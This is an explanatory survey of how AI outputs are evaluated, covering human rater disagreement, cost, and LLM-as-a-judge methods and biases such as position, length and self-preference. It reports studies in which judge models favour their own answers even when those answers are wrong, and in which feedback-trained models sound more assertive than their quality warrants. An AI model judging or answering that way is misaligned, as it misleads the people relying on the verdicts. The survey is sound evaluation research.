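The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised a model could have let its reputation affect the verdict.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected three blind reviews of each of 45 exam solutions in German law, some written by people, some by people with AI help, and some by models alone. The reviewers had legal training at about the level of Germany's first state exam, so they were not senior lawyers. Although they used the same ten-part rubric, the gap between the highest and lowest score for a solution averaged 23.9 points out of 100. The pass mark was 50, so a solution with a typical gap could score 38, 50 and 62,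 failing with one reviewer and passing with the other two.

Nagl and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between solutions rather than from the reviewers. It was 0.63 for a single reviewer. If r is that figure, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three reviewers this gives 0.84, and getting above 0.9 would take six. Adding reviewers makes the average more stable but doesn't remove an error that all of them share.

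Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hufeld that also found disagreement in legal grading. In that study, 23 graders scored 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The lowest and highest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap tends to widen as more people grade, but only 42% of the grades fell within one point of the average for that answer.

### What a majority vote hides

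Evaluators often reduce several verdicts to one by majority vote. Suppose ten people compare the two replies to the meal-box seller, and six prefer System A's note while four prefer System B's objection. The evaluator records "A" as the correct verdict. A judge that picks B is then marked wrong even though four people agree with it, and it loses as much credit as if all ten had preferred A.

Comparing judges with the majority vote can make two different judges look equally good. Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and they are unanimous on 50 pairs and split 6 to 4 on the other 50. Judge X disagrees with the majority on ten of the split pairs, and Judge Y on ten of the unanimous ones. Both match the majority 90% of the time, but Judge X agrees with an individual rater 78% of the time on average, and Judge Y 70%. The highest possible average agreement with an individual rater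 is 80%, because the raters disagree with one another.

The majority may also be partly due to chance. Even if 60% of the population prefers A, a new group of ten would have a majority for A only 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and favour B 17% of the time.

The vote count also doesn't show why people voted as they did. The four who chose B may have noticed that every box loses £4, in which case the majority verdict is a mistake. If everyone understood the sums but disagreed about how blunt an assistant should be, neither side made an error. Ouyang and colleagues add that when a text particularly affects a minority group, evaluators may want to give that group's preferences more weight. A simple majority gives them less weight if the group is small. Evaluators who keep the full split of votes can at least see which items are contested, and some methods for validating model judges use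 the split directly.

### Is human judgment the gold standard?

On one view, human judgment defines alignment, at least where alignment means satisfying people's preferences. Jiang's definition fits this view because it takes a person's own ranking as the standard. If someone prefers a short answer to a long one, no further fact could make that preference incorrect. Ouyang and colleagues used labellers' preferences as their main measure, but claimed only to have aligned a model with a particular group of people for a particular application.

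Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, argue that human ratings are a useful but imperfect proxy for what evaluators want to measure, because an answer can please a rater without being very useful. Their results also suggest a danger in training on such ratings. Llama 2 13B, whose training relied more heavily on human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

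The disagreement depends largely on what a rater would say with more information. If a rater prefers a confident answer but changes their mind after learning that it contains a false claim, their first judgment was wrong by their own standards. But a rater can know about every error and still prefer a blunt tone without making a mistake. The first position therefore seems right about tone, length and format, but much weaker on accuracy and safety.

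Even a pure preference is hard to measure through annotators, because they have to guess what whoever wrote the prompt wanted. Their judgments also reflect a particular group of people. Among the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the two most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Experts have their own priorities too. In a 2025 study by Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A client who mainly needed correct figures could reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

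The second position also has a difficulty, because Hosking and colleagues relied on their own human judgments to show that crowd workers had missed errors. Their evidence supports careful human judgment over quick human judgment, but doesn't show that evaluators can do without people. They suggest using trained and properly paid annotators, or carefully combining several people's ratings, either of which would raise the cost.

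### Time and money

Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for quality and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical quality rating took about 80 seconds and a typical error check less than three minutes. In that time, workers had to look for several kinds of error in two answers and verify the facts online, so it's not surprising that they missed many errors.

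Expert comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each on average. Comparing two systems on 500 prompts with three raters per prompt would require 1,500 comparisons. At the crowd workers' rates, quality ratings would cost £450 before platform fees and take about 35 hours. At an hour per comparison, experts would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, and would cost £75,000 if they charged £50 an hour.

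One way to save money is to collect fewer ratings per item. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, for reasons of cost. This can be a sensible choice when the aim is to estimate a system's average score. With N ratings in total and k ratings per prompt, the variance of the average is:

(kσₚ² + σᵣ²) / N

Here σₚ² is the variation between prompts and σᵣ² is the variation between raters on the same prompt. The variance is smallest when k is 1, so if new prompts are free and raters err independently, it is better to spread the ratings over more prompts. But one rating per prompt can't show where people disagree, so an evaluator who wants to know that has to collect some repeat ratings.

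Patwardhan and colleagues say they released an automated grader because expert grading is expensive. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

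## How does a single model judge answers, and where does it err?

A language model can grade in an hour what would take experts months, which is useful if its verdicts are good enough. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and described several errors that researchers still test for.

### From prompt to verdict

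The evaluator first chooses a judge model, often a powerful one that a company runs on its own servers. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, object that outsiders can't see how such a model works, and that the company can change it at any time, so a later run may not reproduce the scores. They add that using GPT-4 to grade four kinds of model in four sizes each on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. Cost is now a smaller problem. A full run of the SAGE consistency test takes 19,500 verdicts, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* puts the price at under $7 with an inexpensive model, against about $82,000 for human labelling.

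The evaluator then writes a prompt for the judge, which in the meal-box example would contain the seller's request, the two replies, the rubric on keeping up criticism, and instructions for stating the verdict. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might get the facts wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to reason step by step cut the errors to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut them to 3. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it.

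Evaluators usually ask the judge to give its reasons before its verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. In the SAGE study, most judges became less consistent when told to skip the explanation. On difficult pairs, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly.

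Next, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's text, and sometimes it can't. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, between 1% and 4% of the outputs from Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 were in the wrong format. Losing a few verdicts at random does little harm, but a judge that refuses to discuss violent or illegal material would leave out verdicts that a safety evaluation needs.

Finally, the evaluator may repeat the judgment, because a model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator should also repeat the judgment with the order of the answers swapped.

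### Scores weighted by probability

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) made two additions to pointwise scoring. The first is that the judge model writes its own evaluation steps from a task and a criterion. For the coherence of a news summary, the steps are to identify the article's main points, check that the summary presents them in a logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. The evaluator puts the same steps in the prompt for every summary. The model writes them before it sees any summary, so they are closer to a marking procedure than to reasoning about a particular answer, although the paper calls them a chain of thought.

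The second addition deals with ties. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 usually gives whole numbers, and on some tasks it gives nearly everything a 3. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose the judge gives "3" a probability of 80% and "4" a probability of 20% for one summary, and for another the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 3.4.

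GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 scores per item and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. This estimate is rough. With the probabilities above, 20 samples would tie the two summaries or rank them in the wrong order about 11% of the time. Weighting the scores raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5.

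Safety researchers now use the same formula. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the answer scores 34. An average makes sense when the likely scores are close together. But if the judge gave 60% to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 10, the average would be 58, which is far from both scores and hides a split that an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour would want to see.

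### Judges trained for the job

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus to give evaluators an open judge that could follow rubrics they wrote themselves. The team wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback on every answer. This produced 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour one number. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read an instruction, an answer, a rubric and a reference answer, then write feedback followed by a score.

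These details settle the two surveys' disagreement about who annotated Prometheus's training data. People wrote the first 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 supplied the scores. Each score is the target GPT-4 wrote the answer to meet, so a teacher might score an answer differently, for example one written to earn a 2.

On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tried four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets and found that such results didn't carry over well. Prometheus, which was trained to score answers one at a time, made the right choice between two answers in 25% of cases on one set, and in 54% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers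 compared the scores. GPT-4 chose correctly in 84%.

The fine-tuned judges also did badly on LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better. On its four adversarial sets they chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, while guessing would score 50% and GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Two of the judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, spotted false statements about as well with their original general prompts as with prompts written for that purpose. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for one task, which would defeat the purpose of a judge that takes custom rubrics.

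In the SAGE tests, five of the six newer fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models when comparing similar answers. Skywork-Critic, for instance, was inconsistent on 44% of pairs, compared with 57% for its base model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special training as a judge, was inconsistent on only 25%. The tests didn't check whether the fine-tuned judges followed a changed rubric, so they don't answer Huang and colleagues' main objection.

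### Position bias

Suppose a judge compares answers from Systems A and B to 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A wins 45 pairs in both orders, and B wins 30 in both. In the other 25, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. A's win rate then depends on how the evaluator handles the order.

| Evaluator's rule | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always show A first | 45 + 25 | 70% |
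| Always show A second | 45 | 45% |
| Use both orders and count flips as ties | 45 + 25/2 | 57.5% |
| Use both orders and drop flips | 45/75 | 60% |

The answers and the judge are the same in every row. Counting flips as ties treats the 25 pairs as evenly matched, while dropping them assumes they would have split like the rest. An evaluator who can run only one judgment per pair can choose the order of the answers at random for each pair. A's expected win rate is then also 57.5%, though the rate in a single run would typically differ from that by about 2.5 points by chance.

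Zheng and colleagues recommended counting a comparison as a tie if the judge's verdict flips when the order of the answers is swapped, and evaluators still do this. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the rule with GPT-5.1 as judge. The rule can leave few decisive verdicts. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties, although it may have judged some of these to be ties in both orders.

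Early judge models often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question, so that the answers would be similar, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It favoured the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% of cases. Some of its inconsistency came from the label "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

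Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including several released that year. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. In the example above, the first answer gets 125 of 200 verdicts, or 62.5%, so the bias is 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 0.125 on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Claude Opus 4.6 0.004, GPT-5.4 0.083, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, 0.192. To keep the comparison even, they switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and six other models, which might do better in normal use.

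This measure can hide instability because flips towards the first answer cancel flips towards the second, whereas the flip rate counts both. Norman and colleagues report flip rates for 16 judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

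Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change from one task to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict on news summaries depended on their order in 329 samples, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 such samples. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but an evaluator still can't safely measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the results of another.

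### Length bias

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five points became one of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

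In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They think this suggests the problem has shrunk, but warn that they used only one prompt template. Unlike the padding test, which keeps the content the same, their measure used ordinary pairs of answers that varied in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were slightly worse on average, a judge could reward length and still show no correlation. A padding test on current judges would be more convincing.

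A preference for the longer answer isn't always an error, either. System B's reply to the meal-box seller could be longer because it suggests which costs to cut. Some leaderboards adjust win rates statistically for length, which helps only if the extra length doesn't reflect useful content.

### Self-preference

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Zheng and colleagues compared the judgments of models with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

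Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a way to detect whether a model favours its own answers without using human ratings. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with one another's. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, its confidence in its own summaries would be 0.3. If its confidence is instead 0.5, the two figures add up to 1.2, so at least one of the judges must be favouring itself relative to any standard they could share. In the study, the sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

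Panickssery and colleagues then asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and this relationship also held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labelled as their own, but on the other set the swap had no clear effect. The researchers accept that this evidence doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

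A model may favor model-written text without recognizing it. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where human judges preferred the human version. They suggest that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it judges. However, the human judges barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are weak evidence that GPT-4 was wrong.

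Questions with a correct answer make it easier to separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that much of capable models' preference for their own answers is legitimate, because those answers are better. But when a capable model gets a question wrong, it tends to favor its own answer more strongly than a weaker model would. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

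But a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore adds a baseline, which is how often the judge picks a wrong answer by another model of similar ability. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

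Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this with several models and answers to medical questions. If the other models rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is two places. The answer's quality can't explain that difference, because all the models ranked the same text. The difference could still reflect different standards, for example if the model writes more cautious answers and also ranks cautious answers higher than other models do.

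Not all judges show self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts the human ratings and the average rating from judges in other families, and finds no significant family preference for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models. Some comparisons avoid the problem by design. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 judges two versions of a system, both of which use GPT-5.1 to write answers, so a preference for its own text shouldn't favour either version.

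### How consistent are model judges?

SAGE tests judges without human verdicts. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality.

SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed. The second measure can also detect cycles, where the judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

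The table shows the results for five of the 13 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and for people.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.4 | 7.7 |
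| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The two measures overlap heavily, because the two verdicts in an unstable pair contradict each other and so every such pair accounts for at least one change. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 unstable pairs per question. That leaves about 0.3 of its 4.1 changes for cycles and other contradictions between pairs. Most of what SAGE detects in this judge is therefore sensitivity to order or randomness.

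The table's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for people measure different things, so they don't show that the model is more consistent than a person. The 25.0% is how often the model gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair when the order is switched. The human figures come from 20 graduate students, and the researchers deliberately gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the 33.2% is how often two people disagree. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to show the same person both orders, far enough apart in time for the person to forget the first verdict.

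SAGE tested whether judges were unstable because they changed their criteria from pair to pair, perhaps rewarding detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. The judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs. This reduced instability by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that was unstable on 40% of pairs would still be unstable on about 34%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the instability, but not most of it.

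Judges' verdicts are also inconsistent across formats. The researchers had each model score answers one at a time, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won when the same model compared the two directly. The two formats matched on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones for GPT-5-Chat, and on 69% and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easy version, 12 of the 13 judges had a lower match rate on safety questions than on any of the other four categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on safety was only 34%. On the hard version, safety was the lowest category for just two judges.

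The researchers attribute the general mismatch between the two formats to a poorly calibrated internal scale. On safety questions, ties could be another cause. If several models refuse a dangerous request, a pointwise judge may reasonably give all the refusals full marks, while a pairwise judge may pick the more polite one. The formats then disagree even though neither verdict is wrong. An evaluator who needs to know whether a system is safe enough should use pointwise scoring in such cases.

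### Why consistency isn't correctness

A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, because swapping the answers wouldn't change its verdict and ranking answers by length never produces a cycle. But it would choose a false answer over a true one whenever the false answer was longer.

The SAGE researchers argue that their test still gives some information about accuracy, because contradictory verdicts can't all be right. The number of changes needed to make the verdicts consistent is therefore the minimum number of errors. Across the 13 judges, this number had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on 599 questions that had known preferences. But those judges range from small open models to some of the strongest of 2025, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is less informative about two judges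 of similar strength, or about one that has learned a simple rule such as favouring longer answers.

Repeating the same prompt is an even weaker check. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that a judge always repeats its verdicts. Yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and picked the correct answer on only 64.5% of JudgeBench items, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

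## How closely does a single model judge agree with people?

In the best-known study of this question, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The study covered chat answers of very uneven quality. On other tasks, agreement between model judges and people ranges from nearly as high as agreement among people to worse than chance.

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench raters

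Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. The raters compared two anonymous answers at a time and gave about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged the same kind of pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict flipped when the order changed.

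Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows agreement for the first turn of each conversation.

| Verdicts counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Clear wins only | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The often-quoted claim that GPT-4 agrees with people "over 80%" of the time comes from the second row. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. People agreed with one another 67% and 82% of the time, respectively.

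Dropping ties raises the figure partly because it is easier to agree by chance on two options than on three. It also removes the hardest cases. GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner in 859 of 1,343 comparisons, and agreed on about 730 of those. In the other 484, at least one of them had no clear winner. They agreed about 886 times over the whole set, so they agreed on only about 156 of these 484, or 32%. After correcting for chance with the random rates in the table, agreement is still higher without ties (0.70) than with them (0.49).

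Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, when both the model and the visitor picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the visitor 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. But GPT-4 and the visitor both picked a winner in 63% of comparisons, against 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 64%, compared with 54% and 53% for the other two.

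A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore agree with people more often than a typical person does. On clear wins, the majority verdict agreed with individual raters 90% of the time, though that figure is probably somewhat high because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4's 85% lies between this ceiling and the 81% agreement between two people.

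Agreement also depends on which models the judge compares. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. An evaluator choosing between two strong current models should expect agreement closer to 70%. The study was about helpfulness, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about agreement on honesty or safety.

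When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, but others may have deferred to a fluent argument, so a changed vote is poor evidence that the judge was right.

### Twenty datasets, and very mixed results

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. The models mostly received the original raters' instructions, plus an instruction to give a label without explaining it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead didn't reliably improve their agreement with people.

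The table gives some of GPT-4o's results. The ceiling, given where the researchers could estimate it, is the agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all raters.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o and people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar) | Kappa | 0.84 | not estimated |
| The same, with wrong answers made to look good | Kappa | 0.58 | not estimated |
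| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of chat replies (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o could exceed the ceiling on recipes because a single rater's judgments are noisy. GPT-4o's average kappa over the tasks with fixed categories was 0.28, the same as for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Its average Spearman correlation on graded tasks was 0.50. No model was best on every task, and a judge's score on one task was a poor predictor of its score on another.

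The safety results are the most worrying for anyone who evaluates alignment in the narrow sense. All six models in the main results had negative kappas on DICES-990, so they must have differed from people systematically. Raters disagreed a lot about the DICES conversations, so no judge could have scored very high. Models also refused some of these items, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one, but random verdicts pull kappa towards zero rather than below it.

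Models and people may sometimes disagree because they use the same labels differently. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01 on JUDGE-BENCH's medical safety data. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that a nurse labelling this data often chose "not medical" where three other models chose "non-serious". They used a small set of examples to learn which human label each model label corresponded to. Agreement on that question rose from 6–11% to 68–80%.

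That gain may overstate how closely the judges' ratings tracked the nurse's. On a related question about how risky the patient's query was, agreement with the nurse rose from between 21% and 43% to almost exactly 85% for all three judges. This would happen if the mapping always returned the nurse's most common label. Kappa would reveal such a mapping, but the study reports only percentages.

On graded tasks, all the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly judged different datasets, so the difficulty of the material could also explain the difference. If non-experts and models do rely on the same surface features, agreement with crowd workers could overstate a judge's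 accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed many errors in confident answers, and a judge that missed the same errors would get a high agreement score.

The models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on text from other models. Evaluators mostly use judges on model-written text, so validating a judge on human writing could overstate how closely it will agree with people in practice.

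### Law exams and small local judges

The German-law benchmark BenGER tests a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on much harder material. The judge graded each exam solution using the task, an expert's reference solution and a ten-dimension rubric. Nagl and colleagues compared its grades with three blind reviews of each of 45 solutions and report a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60.

Errors in the human grades limit how high the judge's correlation of 0.76 could have been. If reviewers err independently, their reliability (0.63 for one and 0.84 for an average of three) implies that even a perfect grader would correlate with the average of the three reviews at only about √0.84 ≈ 0.92. A fourth reviewer would correlate with it at about √(0.63 × 0.84) ≈ 0.73. So if the 0.76 is also a correlation with that average, the judge did about as well as one more reviewer would have. With only 45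 solutions, the difference between 0.76 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

Much smaller judges can do far worse on far simpler text. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), an instruction-tuned GPT-2, tiny by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two judge models that run on a personal computer each scored every answer three times on the same scale.

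| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove its average overscoring but leave the correlation at 0.275, because the answers would stay in the same wrong order.

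This result is weak evidence about judges in general. Both judges are small and fairly old, and a stronger model might have had no trouble with GPT-2's answers. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, perhaps because many of the answers were plainly right or wrong. If so, the judges' results are even worse than they look.

### A test for replacing a rater

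These figures are not enough to tell whether a judge is good enough, because a correlation of 0.76 might be excellent in law and poor in arithmetic. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge directly with the people it might replace. Its method, the alt-test, needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each pick the better answer in 100 pairs, with no ties allowed, and a model judges the same pairs. For each pair, the evaluator first checks whether Ana's verdict or the model's better matches the verdicts of Ben and Cleo. If Ana chose answer A while Ben, Cleo and the model chose B, the model matches better. If Ana and the model chose the same answer, or if Ben and Cleo disagreed, Ana and the model match equally well. The evaluator then does the same for Ben and for Cleo.

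| Rater set aside | Judge closer | Level | Rater closer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 67 | 18 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 10 | 72 | 18 | 0.012 |
| Cleo | 4 | 78 | 18 | 0.09 |

The rater is closer than the judge on 18 pairs in every row because, with two options, a rater can only be closer when all three people agree and the judge disagrees with them.

Next, the evaluator works out two proportions for each rater. For Ana, the judge was at least as close on 82% of pairs, and she was at least as close on 85%. The judge doesn't have to win outright, because it is cheaper than a person. It only has to avoid losing by more than a margin, ε:

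judge's proportion > rater's proportion − ε

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Ana, Ben and Cleo are experts, the judge needs more than 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 against Ana. It scores 0.82. The p-values in the table come from a one-sided paired t-test, which checks whether the difference from 0.65 is unlikely to be luck.

Running three tests makes it more likely that the judge wins at least one by chance, so the evaluator corrects for this with stricter thresholds. With three raters, the evaluator compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats Ana and Ben but not Cleo. The test requires it to beat at least half of the raters, so it passes.

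The margin ε lets the judge pass even though each of the three people was closer to the other two more often than the judge was. If the three were crowd workers, ε would be 0.1 and the judge would beat none of them. A judge can therefore replace an expert more easily than a crowd worker who gives exactly the same verdicts. This makes sense financially, since experts cost more, but a pass does not mean that the judge is as accurate as an expert.

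Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on data from MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. This may not contradict Zheng and colleagues, because the sample had only 120 items with about two ratings each, so setting one rater aside left roughly one person to compare with. A judge can fail the test because it is bad or because there is too little data to show that it is good enough.

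The results also varied within datasets. In the dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the other nine aspects. An evaluator who validates a judge on one criterion can't assume it works on another.

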